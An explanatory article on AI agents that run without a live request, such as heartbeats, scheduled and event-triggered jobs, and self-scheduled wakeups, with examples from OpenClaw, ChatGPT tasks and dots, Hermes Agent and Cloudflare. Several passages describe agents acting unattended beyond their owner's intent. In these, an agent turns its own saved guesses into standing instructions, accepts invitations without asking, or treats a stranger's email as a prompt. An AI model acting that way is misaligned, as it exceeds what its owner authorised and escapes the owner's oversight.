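# When AI assistants act without a live request: scheduled, event-driven and self-triggered actions

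## What does it mean for an assistant to act without a live request?

Most people know AI assistants as programs that answer when somebody types a question. Since 2025, a growing number of them also run without anyone typing anything. When a timer goes off or an email arrives, the software starts the assistant, which reads what is waiting and decides whether to act on it. It may answer a message, tidy some files, post something, or resume work on a goal from last week. The assistant's owner is the person it acts for, usually using that person's accounts.

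Suppose an owner told such an assistant weeks ago to "manage my inbox". At 3 a.m. on a Wednesday, while the owner is asleep, the assistant finds an invitation to a meeting on Thursday at ten. The owner has never mentioned this meeting, but the calendar shows that hour free, and the owner has written to the sender twice before. The assistant could accept, decline, draft a reply and leave it for the morning, message the owner now, or do nothing.

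A live request is an instruction the owner has just given and whose result the owner is waiting for. Here the assistant has only a standing mandate, an open-ended instruction that stays in force until the owner changes it. Products already come close to this case. When the technology journalist Casey Newton tried one of OpenAI's new agents in September 2026, it turned down a radio-show request that clashed with his schedule, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). A producer who receives such a refusal cannot tell whether the owner ordered it a minute earlier or the agent inferred it from some general instruction. The difference is large for the owner, who made a decision about the show only in the first case.

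### What an agent is, and what it knows at 3 a.m.

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Between calls it does nothing, so it cannot monitor an inbox, and it has the current time only if the input text includes it. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act on things outside the conversation. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, call that software the harness; it handles the calls to the model, the tools, the memory and the permissions. When people say that an agent "wakes", they mean that the harness has sent the model a prompt.

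A tool is an operation the harness carries out when the model outputs a request for it, such as searching the mail, reading a calendar or sending a message. The ChatGPT agent that OpenAI released in July 2025 had a visual browser for graphical pages, a text browser for simpler look-ups, a terminal for typed commands and direct connections to other services. The Decoder reported that OpenAI let the model choose the best one for each job.

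An agent turn is one run of the model, from the prompt it receives to its final reply, including any tool use in between. For the invitation, the harness might start a turn by sending a prompt that contains the standing instructions, the time and the new message. The model uses a tool to request Thursday's calendar, and the harness fetches it and adds it to the text. The model does the same for earlier mail from the same sender, then either has the harness send an acceptance or stops. Some harnesses treat a fixed final reply, such as HEARTBEAT_OK, as a quiet result and show the owner nothing. A turn that takes place while the owner is not watching, as this one does, is an unattended run.

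Two stores of text carry information from one turn to the next. A session is the running record of one conversation or task, which the harness gives back to the model at each turn. Stored memory is text that the harness keeps outside any single session, as notes, preferences or summaries, and adds to later prompts. The owner does not necessarily write it. In June 2026 ChatGPT began to update its memories automatically, keeping the details "it determines are most important" (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). So "manage my inbox" reaches the model at 3 a.m. only because the harness stored the phrase or a summary of it. If the owner complained on Friday about having too many meetings, the complaint reaches the model only if an earlier turn saved it.

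Oh and colleagues describe the same process in symbols. At each step the agent has a context *c*, which is everything available to it. It uses *c* to build a representation *z* of the user and the surroundings, chooses an action *a* based on *c* and *z*, and then adds the action and whatever it observes next to the context for the following step. An owner's request is only one of the things *c* can contain. Without a request, the procedure still runs and produces an action, which may be to do nothing.

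### Four kinds of wakeup

A wakeup is any event that starts the model running without a live request. The simplest kind is the heartbeat, which prompts the agent at regular intervals to check whether anything needs attention. OpenClaw, open-source agent software that owners can run on their own computers, uses heartbeats. The 3 a.m. invitation is the kind of thing an agent finds during a heartbeat.

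A scheduled job is a wakeup at a set time or interval with a defined task. Programmers call it a cron job, after cron, the program that has long started routine work on Unix computers. "Every weekday at nine, summarise the overnight news about my company" is a scheduled job. A heartbeat also runs on a clock, but its prompt has the assistant check whether there is anything to do instead of giving it a defined task.

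An event trigger wakes the assistant when something happens outside it, such as an email arriving or a file changing. Since August 2026, ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to set tasks to start when a Gmail message arrives, somebody posts in a Slack channel, or a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to a program's code) changes. OpenAI gives modest examples, such as summarising an email announcing that registration has opened or drafting next steps after a client shares feedback.

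A self-scheduled wakeup is one that the agent arranged for itself in an earlier turn. For example, an agent that has written to a plumber might schedule a wakeup for Friday to check whether the plumber has answered. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI released in July 2026 for longer tasks, as an agent that "schedules its own tasks". That phrase may overstate what the product does. OpenAI's release notes mention tasks that run once, repeat, or watch for changes, but don't specify whether the owner or the agent schedules them.

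### Who chose the moment, and who chose the action

A schedule controls only when the model runs. Whoever sets it may not be the one who decides what the model does then. The owner of a 9 a.m. report has fixed both the time and the task in advance. With a heartbeat, the owner (or whoever wrote the software's default settings) has fixed only the interval, and the agent may do anything its instructions and tools allow.

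| Wakeup | Who chose the moment | Who chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | The owner, or the software's default setting | The agent |
| Scheduled job | Usually the owner | The owner, in the wording of the task |
| Event trigger | Whoever or whatever causes the event, within limits the owner set | The owner or the agent, depending on how much the instruction spells out |
| Self-scheduled wakeup | The agent, in an earlier turn | The agent, partly in the earlier turn and partly on waking |

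Many cases don't fit neatly into one row. The monitoring tasks that OpenAI introduced in June 2026 look for changes to a subject the owner has named, but the agent judges whether anything is "worth reporting" before it notifies the owner. Event triggers vary even more in how much they leave the agent to decide, from "summarise any message from the school", which leaves little, to "deal with any message from the school", which leaves nearly everything.

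Oh and colleagues draw finer distinctions. They separate what triggers the search for useful work (an ongoing request, an outside event, or the agent's own review) from what work the agent picks, when it does the work, and how far it goes. The agent can go to three depths. It may prepare material without presenting it, suggest something for the user to review, or execute without further confirmation. For the meeting invitation, preparing would mean checking the calendar and keeping a note, suggesting would mean leaving a draft acceptance, and executing would mean sending it. The same heartbeat can lead to any of these, so an owner who knows only what triggered the agent knows little about what it then did.

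Their definition of proactivity is slightly different. It counts behaviour as proactive when the agent anticipates a need "without an explicit request". The 9 a.m. report doesn't qualify, because the owner explicitly asked for it earlier. But it still runs without a live request, and that alone can cause errors, because even a precise instruction can go out of date. If the company changes its name, for example, the report will keep searching for the old one.

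### What goes missing along with the request

A request made in October is weaker evidence of what the owner wants in December than one made a minute ago, and its wording does not show whether it is out of date. OpenAI met a mild form of this problem with Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that researched topics for users overnight. At launch, OpenAI warned that users might get "tips for a project you already completed". A useless tip wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, but an acceptance sent on behalf of a finished project also wastes other people's time, and somebody has to write to them to undo it.

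People who make a live request also tend to stay and watch. If the agent picks the wrong Thursday, the owner can see the mistake and object, often before anything has been sent. According to The Decoder, users of the 2025 ChatGPT agent could interrupt it, take over its browser or stop a task at any time. Those controls don't much help someone who is asleep. The same agent also asked permission before any action with consequences. This kind of approval gate, where the agent must wait for the owner's consent before acting, does protect a sleeping owner, but the work may stop until morning.

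The result of an unattended run may also sit unread in a log or a sent-mail folder, because no one is waiting for it. The owner may first hear of the Thursday meeting when the organiser asks why they are late. By then the agent may have saved a note that it accepts invitations from this sender, and in next week's turn it could treat that note as settled practice.

Still, these assistants are attractive largely because they can work while the owner is away. Oh and colleagues put scenarios to 30 participants, who often rejected help that competed with what they were doing but accepted it, even when the output needed correcting, if the agent scheduled it for "sleep time", any inactive stretch between periods of work. However, their trust fell sharply after a single case in which the agent intervened more or less than they wanted, even when the outcome was correct, and a return to the preferred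 behaviour did not necessarily restore it. Thirty people's judgments of scenarios are thin evidence of how owners treat real agents, but they suggest that the owner in the 3 a.m. case might welcome a draft acceptance with a mistake in it and be annoyed if the agent had already sent a flawless one.

### From reminders to always-on agents

Researchers were weighing the benefits of unrequested help against the drawbacks of interruptions by 1999, when Eric Horvitz published work that Oh and colleagues draw on. Consumer products built on language models have a much shorter history. According to OpenAI's own notes, the company released a beta version of tasks on 14 January 2025 to Plus, Pro and Teams subscribers, who could then ask ChatGPT to "do things for you at a future time". The subscriber specified both the task and the time. When tasks got their own page in June 2026, Bonifacic (2026), in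 *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*, admitted to never having thought of asking the chatbot to do something in the future.

Pulse followed on 25 September 2025, as a preview for Pro users on phones. On a fixed daily schedule, it did research overnight, using its memory of the user, past chats and feedback, and delivered a set of visual summaries. The model now chose many of the topics, though users could steer it. Because Pulse produced only things to read, a bad guess did little harm.

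In early 2026 OpenClaw spread among people willing to run an agent on their own machines with access to their files and accounts. Oh and colleagues name it as one of the frameworks that, together with capable open models and consumer hardware, let anyone run an always-available personal agent.

OpenAI then partly reversed course. On 17 June 2026 it announced the end of Pulse, giving Pro users 14 more days of access, until about 1 July. Users who still wanted daily updates could ask ChatGPT to schedule a briefing, so the model's overnight reading again required an instruction from the user. OpenAI added event triggers on 25 August, as Bonifacic (2026) reported that day in *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool*.

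On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, which it calls "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots*. An owner gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, contrasts dots with the ChatGPT of earlier years, which people opened when they needed an answer, because a dot keeps working after the chat closes. Subscribers on the more expensive plans got dots first. By the end of October some Pro users in the United States could receive text messages that their dot initiated.

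OpenAI opened dots to Plus users worldwide on 2 December 2026, after a trial with selected Plus subscribers in November. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives the example of a "standing assignment" to watch an internet bill, under which a dot could flag a price rise and look for a better deal. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI also promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a dot notices, without being asked, that a television the owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and checks the shop's price-match policy. It then asks for the owner's approval before starting a refund request.

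## How does a wakeup turn into an action?

OpenClaw is a useful example because its documentation is public. Its harness is a program called the Gateway, which runs continuously on the owner's computer or on a server. The Gateway keeps track of the time, determines whether to call the model, and handles the model's output. Schedules don't trigger while the Gateway is off.

OpenClaw's developers rebuilt this system in the second half of 2026. In the middle of the year, heartbeats had their own mechanism, but by November they were ordinary scheduled jobs. The older version shows the steps more clearly, and the newer one kept most of them.

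### From the timer to the prompt

OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documents the mid-2026 version. By default, the timer went off every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of login to Anthropic's models. The Gateway then checked whether to run the heartbeat. If the owner had set active hours of 09:00 to 22:00, the Gateway skipped a heartbeat due at 3 a.m., and the meeting invitation waited until morning. If the owner had not set active hours, heartbeats continued all night. The Gateway also postponed a heartbeat while the main conversation or a scheduled job was busy, and skipped it if the owner had switched off every way of displaying the result.

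OpenClaw also checked HEARTBEAT.md, a short checklist in the agent's workspace (the folder where it keeps its files). The sample checklist in the documentation starts with a quick scan of the owner's inboxes for anything urgent. Owners could also list tasks with their own intervals, such as checking unread email every 30 minutes and the calendar every two hours. OpenClaw then put only the tasks that were due into the prompt, and if none were due, it didn't call the model.

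A HEARTBEAT.md containing only blank lines, headings or comments also stopped the run, which saved the cost of a model call. But if the file was missing, "the heartbeat still runs and the model decides what to do". An owner might well delete the file to stop the checks, which would instead give the agent more freedom. New owners were unlikely to run into this, because the *HEARTBEAT.md template* that came with OpenClaw contained only comments. A new agent therefore made no heartbeat calls until somebody added a task.

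If nothing stopped the run, the Gateway sent the model a prompt. The default prompt instructed the model to read HEARTBEAT.md if it existed and to "follow it strictly". The next instruction was "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", and the last was to reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention.

The Gateway sent this text as a user message, the same form as anything the owner types. The harness had a record that the run was a heartbeat, but the model had to infer this from the wording, with some help from its system prompt, the background instructions that come before a conversation. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, the agent's workspace instructions file, described a heartbeat as a message that "matches the configured heartbeat prompt".

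If the owner said "manage my inbox" in a chat some weeks ago and never added it to the checklist, it is arguably an old task from a prior chat, so an agent that follows the instruction about old tasks literally would leave the inbox alone. Owners can avoid this by writing such requests into workspace files as standing orders, which, according to OpenClaw's *Automation*, reach the model in every session.

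It's hard to tell how much initiative the developers wanted the default prompt to encourage. OpenClaw called the prompt "intentionally broad" and explained this by quoting "Consider outstanding tasks" and a phrase about checking up on "your human" in the daytime. Neither appears in the default prompt printed on the same page. They are probably left over from an earlier, looser version.

### What the agent could choose to do

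A heartbeat started a full agent turn with access to tools. The model's actions during that turn depended heavily on AGENTS.md, which encouraged activity even though the heartbeat prompt discouraged it. Under the heading "Be Proactive", OpenClaw told the agent not to "just reply HEARTBEAT_OK every time". The agent was supposed to rotate through several checks two to four times a day: urgent email, the next day or two of the calendar, social media mentions, and the weather if the owner might go out.

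The same file listed reasons for the agent to contact its owner, which included an important email, an event less than two hours away, or more than eight hours since the agent had last said anything. It also told the agent to stay quiet when the owner was clearly busy, and between 23:00 and 08:00 unless something was urgent. At 04:00, an agent that had last spoken at 19:00 therefore had a reason to contact the owner and a reason to stay quiet, and the mid-2026 version of the file had no general rule for choosing between them.

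The agent didn't need permission to tidy its memory files, check on projects, update documentation, or "commit and push" its own code changes. It had to ask before sending emails, publishing posts, or doing "anything that leaves the machine". These two lists overlap, because pushing normally uploads changes to a server that other people use.

An agent that followed these instructions could have read the calendar at 3 a.m. and saved a note about the free hour, but it would have had to ask before accepting the invitation, because accepting meant sending something to another person. A meeting on Thursday was not urgent enough to wake anyone, so the agent would have ended the turn without notifying anyone and raised the invitation after eight. However, AGENTS.md is only text in the model's prompt. A model can misread it, or give more weight to a checklist line such as "deal with invitations"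 that it has also been told to follow strictly.

The turn had a time limit, which was ten minutes by default for a half-hourly heartbeat. Stopping the turn at that limit would not recall an email the agent had already sent.

### The quiet result and the 300-character rule

When the model finished, the Gateway checked whether the reply started or ended with HEARTBEAT_OK. If it did, the Gateway removed HEARTBEAT_OK. If 300 characters or fewer remained, the Gateway discarded them and showed the owner nothing. Otherwise, it sent the remaining text as a message. HEARTBEAT_OK in the middle of a reply had no special effect.

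The allowance is sensible for a model that adds a polite sentence to its "nothing to report". But the Gateway measured only the length of the text, so it could also discard a short report of something important. Suppose the agent accepted the invitation and then replied "HEARTBEAT_OK. Accepted Thursday's meeting at ten." The organiser would get the acceptance, but the owner would get no message. OpenClaw told models to leave the marker out of any alert, so this would be the model's mistake, but an easy one to make if the model uses the marker to mean "all is well". The agent could instead call a tool to state explicitly whether to notify the owner, and the Gateway followed that answer over anything in the text.

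The delivery target for heartbeats was "none" by default, so the agent ran but its reply, even a proper alert, stayed inside OpenClaw. Owners who wanted messages had to name a channel, such as WhatsApp, or choose "last", which sent the reply to the outside channel they had used most recently. The target controlled only where the final reply went, so anything the agent did with its tools during the turn still took effect.

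So an owner who had no messages by morning couldn't tell from that alone what had happened overnight. The Gateway might have skipped every heartbeat, the agent might have checked and found nothing, or it might have acted without reporting to anyone.

### Scheduled jobs, and how much of the past the model receives

Heartbeats ran at approximate times, because a busy agent delayed them. For an exact time, owners used scheduled jobs, which could run once, at a fixed interval, or on a cron expression, a compact code for times such as "seven every morning". OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* describes two ways these jobs could run at unexpected times. Recurring jobs set for the top of the hour could start up to five minutes late unless the owner requested exact timing. An expression that looked like it meant "9 a.m. on the 15th, but only if it's a Monday" ran on every 15th and every Monday, which is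 five or six times a month instead of at most once.

More importantly, a heartbeat ran by default in the main session, so the model received the owner's conversation history along with the prompt. OpenClaw put this at about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per heartbeat, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is up to 4.8 million tokens with the history and at most 240,000 without it. This gives owners a strong reason to choose fresh sessions, but the agent then loses information it may need.

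| Kind of run, mid-2026 | Timing | What the model received |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat, default settings | About every 30 minutes | The heartbeat prompt, the workspace files and the main conversation |
| Heartbeat in an isolated session | About every 30 minutes | The heartbeat prompt and the workspace files |
| Scheduled job in an isolated session | At the set time | The job's own prompt and the workspace files |
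| Scheduled job in a named session | At the set time | The job's prompt and the record of its earlier runs |

Suppose the owner of the inbox grumbled on Monday that the Thursday group was a waste of time and perhaps they should drop it. A heartbeat with the full history includes that remark, so the agent might decline the invitation, although the owner was only thinking aloud. An isolated job with the prompt "accept invitations that fit my calendar" doesn't include the remark, so the agent accepts. The same model with the same tools could therefore take opposite actions, and the owner might object to either.

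Long histories contain many half-formed plans of this kind, which is presumably why the default heartbeat prompt included a warning against inferring tasks from old chats. A fresh session avoids this problem but loses any corrections unless someone wrote them into the job or a file. An isolated run might also lack the agent's long-term memory file, which AGENTS.md reserved for the main session to keep personal details out of group chats.

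*Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) describes an assistant that plans a good-luck message for the morning of a user's interview. The user later says that the employer has cancelled the interview, but the assistant sends the message anyway. To prevent this, Yang proposes storing each future message as a plan that later events can change or cancel. Reaching the scheduled time "does not itself authorize delivery", so the system reconsiders the plan against the current conversation just before sending the message.

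A heartbeat with full history already comes close to this, since the model decides what to say only after it wakes. Yang objects that a heartbeat usually schedules just the next decision, so the system has no separate list of pending messages that it can keep, postpone or withdraw individually. The isolated jobs that many owners use have a more basic problem. Each job runs with its original instruction, and the agent has no reason to check whether the interview is still on unless that instruction tells it to.

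A heartbeat that shares the main session can also affect the owner's live conversation. Some owners set a small, cheap model for heartbeats. OpenClaw warned that a heartbeat could leave the session on that model, so the owner's next live message might go to a model too small to hold the conversation.

### Events and finished work

An event trigger can avoid a timer's wasted model calls by having an ordinary program watch for a change. In the version of OpenClaw documented in November 2026, owners can attach a short script to a schedule, and the Gateway calls the model only when the script's condition is true. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* gives the example of a proposed code change on GitHub whose automated tests are still running. The script compares the current test results with those it saved last time. If they differ, it passes on a description of the change, which OpenClaw adds to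 the job's prompt. Such checks can run as often as every 30 seconds.

The prompt may still not specify which action to take. In the example it reads "Respond to the CI status change", where CI means the automated tests. An agent could follow that instruction by posting a summary or by rewriting the code until the tests pass.

OpenClaw can also start a run when a watched program prints a certain line or exits, when another service contacts the Gateway, or when a Gmail message arrives. In the last two cases, someone other than the owner may supply the text that starts the agent. OpenClaw's *Standing intents* describes a similar feature that lets an owner ask for a reminder whenever a certain subject comes up. This isn't a wakeup, because OpenClaw checks for the subject before replying in a conversation already under way.

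A watcher script can fail unnoticed if it reports "no change" whenever its check breaks. OpenClaw's documentation warns that such a script will look "healthy while broken" and tells script authors to have it report the error instead.

A long command that an agent starts during a turn and leaves running in the background can also wake it later. When such a command ended, the mid-2026 version of OpenClaw by default queued a notice and requested a heartbeat. For example, the owner might have told the agent at noon to "download the accounts" and then gone out. When the download finished at four, the agent ran again with the notice and the conversation, and had to decide whether the job was done or the next step was due. The owner's request doesn't make clear whether the agent should start reconciling the accounts.

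### When the agent writes its own instructions

HEARTBEAT.md was an ordinary file that the agent could edit. According to OpenClaw, the agent would do so "if you ask it to". But under the default instructions in AGENTS.md, the agent was "free to edit" the checklist, so an owner who kept those instructions had given permission without being asked.

The next heartbeat prompt included an instruction to follow the checklist strictly and did not distinguish the owner's lines from the agent's. A guess that the agent had saved there, such as "accept invitations from this sender", would therefore have the same authority in the prompt as an instruction from the owner. It would also outlast the conversation in which it made sense.

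OpenClaw also had an optional feature that created follow-ups nobody had requested. OpenClaw's *Inferred commitments* explains that after a conversation, a hidden second run of the model looked through the recent exchange for reasons to check in later. For example, the agent might ask the next day about an interview the owner had mentioned, or ask later about their sleep if they had complained of exhaustion. A later heartbeat delivered the question.

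The developers had limited this feature quite carefully. It was off by default and sent at most three follow-ups a day. Both the hidden search and the later heartbeat ran without tools, so a wrong inference could lead to an unwelcome question but not an unwelcome action. The prompt also warned the model not to obey instructions in the stored note. Even so, they removed the feature in version 2026.8.1 and deleted the stored follow-ups. OpenClaw now directs owners to explicit jobs, "with a schedule and instructions you choose".

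Agents can arrange some of their own wakeups. Some recurring jobs let the agent propose when to run next, within limits the owner sets. For example, if a parcel is due at five, the agent can ask to check again in 30 minutes instead of waiting for the usual interval. The owner can also type /loop followed by a task, without giving an interval. The agent then chooses how often to run the task, between once a minute and once an hour, until the owner stops the job or the job removes itself.

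Agents can also create jobs. When an owner keeps making the same request, the agent may offer to schedule it. In the procedure described in OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the agent restates the time and the task in plain words, waits for a yes, creates the job, and immediately runs it once so that the owner sees a real result. If the test fails, the agent removes the job. Much of this is guidance to the model, and the software does not enforce every step. The limit on tools is firmer. According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, a job that an agent creates can use only the tools available in the turn that created it, and the agent can't widen the list later.

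### Heartbeats become ordinary jobs

OpenClaw later dropped the separate heartbeat. An intermediate version ran it as a system-owned job that owners could not edit through the usual commands. By November 2026, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* described a full replacement, in which an upgrade tool turns each old heartbeat into an ordinary automation job (OpenClaw's current name for a scheduled job) with its own schedule, prompt, delivery settings and run history. OpenClaw no longer creates HEARTBEAT.md or reads it during runs. Instead, each job has "scratch", a private page of notes that OpenClaw adds to the job's prompt.

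During setup, OpenClaw creates one such job, named "Proactive check". It runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider suggests another interval. The job uses the agent's main conversation, waits until the agent is idle, and sends its result to the owner in a direct message. If the owner deletes the job, it does not come back after a restart.

The old default made no model call, because the checklist contained only comments, and sent no messages, because the delivery target was "none". The new job is on from the start and can message the owner. As before, OpenClaw skips the check if its notes are explicitly empty but, oddly, runs it if the notes don't exist. So unless setup writes an empty checklist, a new owner's agent will start looking for things to do within the first half hour.

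Tasks that used to share one checklist now belong in separate jobs, so the owner can pause the inbox check without touching the calendar check. An agent running one job can edit that job's notes but gains no access to other jobs' notes. According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, only the Gateway's owner, an operator and the job's own runs can write those notes. The agent can therefore still record a guess one week and follow it as an instruction the next, but only within the same job.

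The usual marker for a quiet result is now NO_REPLY, and a job can separately record what it found or did without sending a message. This makes quiet results less ambiguous, because the agent no longer has to choose between disturbing the owner and leaving no clear account. Owners may get more messages than before, because the migration dropped the filter that suppressed repeated heartbeat alerts.

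Turning off the regular check no longer seems to turn off the agent. When a background command finishes, the follow-up now runs in the ordinary conversation and needs neither a recurring job nor a working scheduler. If an owner deletes "Proactive check", the agent will still take a turn when a long download ends. Isolated jobs are an exception. If a command is still running when such a job finishes, the command's exit does not start another turn.

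For isolated jobs, OpenClaw now explicitly tells the model that nobody is present to clarify or approve anything, and that its final reply must be the finished result, not a plan or a request for input. This prevents a common problem, where the agent stops at midnight with a question that the owner only sees in the morning. But the rules also discourage useful questions. They steer an agent that is unsure about the Thursday meeting towards settling the matter itself or leaving it out. In trusted scheduled jobs, the job's own wording takes priority over these rules, so owners can avoid this by adding "ask me about doubtful cases" to the job. Approval gates for commands also remain.

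The default workspace instructions changed in the same period. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* keeps the old lists of things to check and reasons to get in touch, but now adds that the agent should stay quiet when it has reasons both to speak and to stay quiet. At night, it should send a message only if something is urgent. The template also narrows the mid-2026 rule that the agent had to ask before sending any email. The agent may now do anything "the user asked for", including sending emails on the owner's behalf, and must ask only about public or outbound actions that the owner did not request.

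That change is reasonable for live requests, since an owner who has just said "email Anna" doesn't want to be asked whether to email Anna. But the old wording required the agent to ask before accepting the 3 a.m. invitation. Now, whether it has to ask depends on whether the owner's instruction to "manage my inbox", given weeks ago, counts as a request to accept it.

An assistant that runs unattended for months also has to recover from crashes. If the Gateway restarts during a scheduled agent run that has not delivered its result, OpenClaw retries the job once and tells the agent to check what it had already done. This doesn't guarantee that each action happens exactly once. If the agent accepted the invitation just before the crash and the calendar has not updated yet, the agent could send a second acceptance.

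### Hermes Agent and Cloudflare

In Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, "heartbeat" has a narrower meaning. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes how the owner types an interval and an instruction into a conversation, for example to check a deployment every ten minutes and report meaningful changes. At each interval, Hermes adds the instruction to the same conversation as an ordinary user message, so the agent has the full history. The owner has already chosen the task, and the agent decides only whether there is anything to report.

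Each conversation can have just one heartbeat. It fires only when the agent is idle, and the owner's messages always go first. If several intervals pass while the computer is off, Hermes runs only one check afterwards. The inserted prompt includes an instruction to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed, described in the documentation as a "don't-invent-work guard". When a user of the messaging version resets a conversation or switches to another, Hermes clears the heartbeat, so an instruction that depended on the old conversation can't outlive it, as one in OpenClaw's checklist easily could.

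Hermes also has scheduled jobs, which always start in a fresh session. Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron* tells owners that the prompt must include everything the agent needs. In Hermes, the owner's choice of command therefore determines the context, whereas in OpenClaw the context is a setting that an owner might never look at.

Cloudflare, which sells internet infrastructure, offers tools for building agents. Its *Autonomous responses* describes two functions for adding a message to a conversation. The first adds the message and starts a model run. The second only adds the message, so the model doesn't process it until the next turn. Developers could use the first for an invitation that expires tonight and the second for a routine receipt. Cloudflare advises them to insert messages only when the conversation is stable, with no reply in progress and no approval outstanding. Its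 sample code waits up to 30 seconds for this, then skips the message.

In these examples, a developer's code writes the prompts in the user's name. For a daily digest, the code inserts "Summarize what happened since your last digest." For incoming mail, it inserts the sender, subject and body of the email, so a stranger's words appear where the model normally finds its owner's. In another example, the code inserts "Continue your research" as a new user message whenever the agent's own reply contains a marker meaning that it needs more research. The sample sets no limit on how many times this can happen.

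## What may commercial assistants do while the owner is away?

An OpenClaw owner can open a folder and read the instructions that steer the agent. Users of paid commercial assistants get settings and help pages instead, and the company often runs the harness on its own machines. The assistant's actions while the user is away therefore depend on what the company lets it do unattended and on how it behaves when it needs approval and the user is unavailable.

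OpenAI has two main products of this kind: ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, which owners set up one at a time, and dots.

### Tasks that start on a clock or an event

An owner creates a ChatGPT task by describing it in ordinary words. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives the example "Let me know when my package is delivered". ChatGPT responds by setting up an hourly check of the owner's Gmail, which it labels "Package Delivery Watch". It chooses Gmail and the hourly interval itself and shows both in a confirmation after creating the task, so an owner who doesn't read the confirmation may not know how often ChatGPT checks their mail.

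The parcel watch is a monitoring task. Such tasks can use information from earlier runs, and they stop when they meet a defined end condition, in this case the parcel's arrival. A task with the instruction "Manage my inbox" has no natural end, so it would continue until the owner stopped it or ChatGPT paused it for inactivity.

How often a task can run depends on the subscription. Free users can run each task at most once a day, within a loose window such as morning or night. Subscribers on eligible paid plans can choose an exact time and repeat a task as often as hourly. OpenAI also limits active tasks to three on the Free and Go plans, five on Plus, ten on Business and Edu, and fifteen on Pro and Enterprise. A Plus subscriber who sets all five tasks to run hourly therefore gets 120 unattended runs a day, and a Pro subscriber with fifteen gets 360.

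ChatGPT lets users group chats and files into projects, but a task created in a project can't open the files stored there. This could surprise someone who sets up a weekly progress report there, because the task couldn't use the project's documents.

Event-triggered tasks run in ChatGPT Work, and Free and Go accounts can't create them. The owner connects an account, describes the event and the action, then reviews three fields called Trigger, Condition and Prompt. For the Thursday invitation, the trigger might be a new Gmail message, the condition a particular sender, and the prompt "accept if I'm free". Gmail tasks can filter by sender or subject. Slack tasks respond to new messages only in channels where the owner has added ChatGPT, and GitHub tasks respond to pull requests only in repositories the owner has authorised.

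ChatGPT can run an owner's event-triggered tasks up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day, counted across all tasks. The daily cap adds no restriction, because it is 24 times the hourly one. ChatGPT may also group several events into one run, so a busy hour won't necessarily use up the allowance. The caps probably limit OpenAI's costs more than the owner's risk. If ChatGPT has misunderstood a task's instruction and has permission to send replies without asking, it can send many wrong replies overnight within these limits.

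In OpenAI's Enterprise, Edu and healthcare workspaces, an administrator must allow event-triggered tasks before members can create any. OpenAI tells healthcare customers not to use these tasks for protected health information, because its agreement on handling patient data doesn't cover them.

Owners can also share a task through a link. The link includes the title, instructions, schedule and original time zone, but no memories, past results or access to accounts. The recipient reviews the task and saves a separate copy, which uses the recipient's own apps and permissions, so the same instructions can have a different effect. "Accept invitations that fit my calendar" is fairly safe for someone who records every commitment in a calendar, but risky for someone who doesn't. If the owner later rewrites the task to fix this problem, copies already saved don't change.

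### A task the owner did not set up

Connecting an app to ChatGPT does not by itself create an event-triggered task. However, linking a bank or investment account to ChatGPT Finances, its feature for questions about the user's own money, "may create a Weekly finances update task". OpenAI gives this explanation under the question "Why did I receive a Weekly finances update I did not create?" People who already used Finances may get a single notification when OpenAI adds the task.

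Here OpenAI chose both the task and its schedule, and treated the owner's decision to connect an account as sufficient reason to start a weekly run. The harm is small, because the update is only text to read and the owner can pause or delete it on the Scheduled page. But somebody who connected a bank account to ask one question about last month's spending hasn't obviously agreed to a weekly review of their spending. Owners who want to know what runs in their name now have to check the task list, because it can include tasks they didn't ask for.

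### Reading, changing, and who draws the line

Whether a scheduled task can act on other services depends on the permissions of the apps it uses. As of August 2026, owners could have up to four settings to choose from, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Applied to the 3 a.m. invitation, they would work roughly like this:

| Setting | What ChatGPT may do without asking | The 3 a.m. invitation |
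|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing in the connected app | ChatGPT stops before reading the email |
| Allow read actions | Read | ChatGPT reads the email and the calendar, then stops before accepting |
| Allow low-risk actions | Read, and make changes that ChatGPT rates as low-risk | ChatGPT may accept, ask first or refuse, depending on how it rates an acceptance |
| Allow all actions | Any supported action | ChatGPT can accept without asking |

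The strictest setting is poorly suited to overnight work, because someone would have to be awake to approve reading new mail before the assistant could even summarize it. The standard account-wide menu doesn't include "Allow all actions." Owners may find that option for an individual app or account, and OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk.

"Allow low-risk actions" is the hardest setting to predict. OpenAI writes that an action may need additional review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or "be difficult to undo". Its examples include sending an email or comment and creating or editing a file or record. These cover most of what an inbox assistant could do besides reading, so it's hard to guess which changes would count as low-risk. Accepting a meeting invitation, for example, is a doubtful case because the owner can withdraw the acceptance in seconds, but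 the organiser may already have booked a room.

ChatGPT may also deny a request without showing any approval prompt, so the owner will not find every doubtful action waiting for approval in the morning.

Owners can set permissions separately for each connected account, even within the same app. Someone with two Gmail addresses could let ChatGPT make changes in the one for newsletters but only read the one for clients' mail. This is probably the most useful control for a standing mandate, since it limits the assistant's bad guesses to an account where they matter less.

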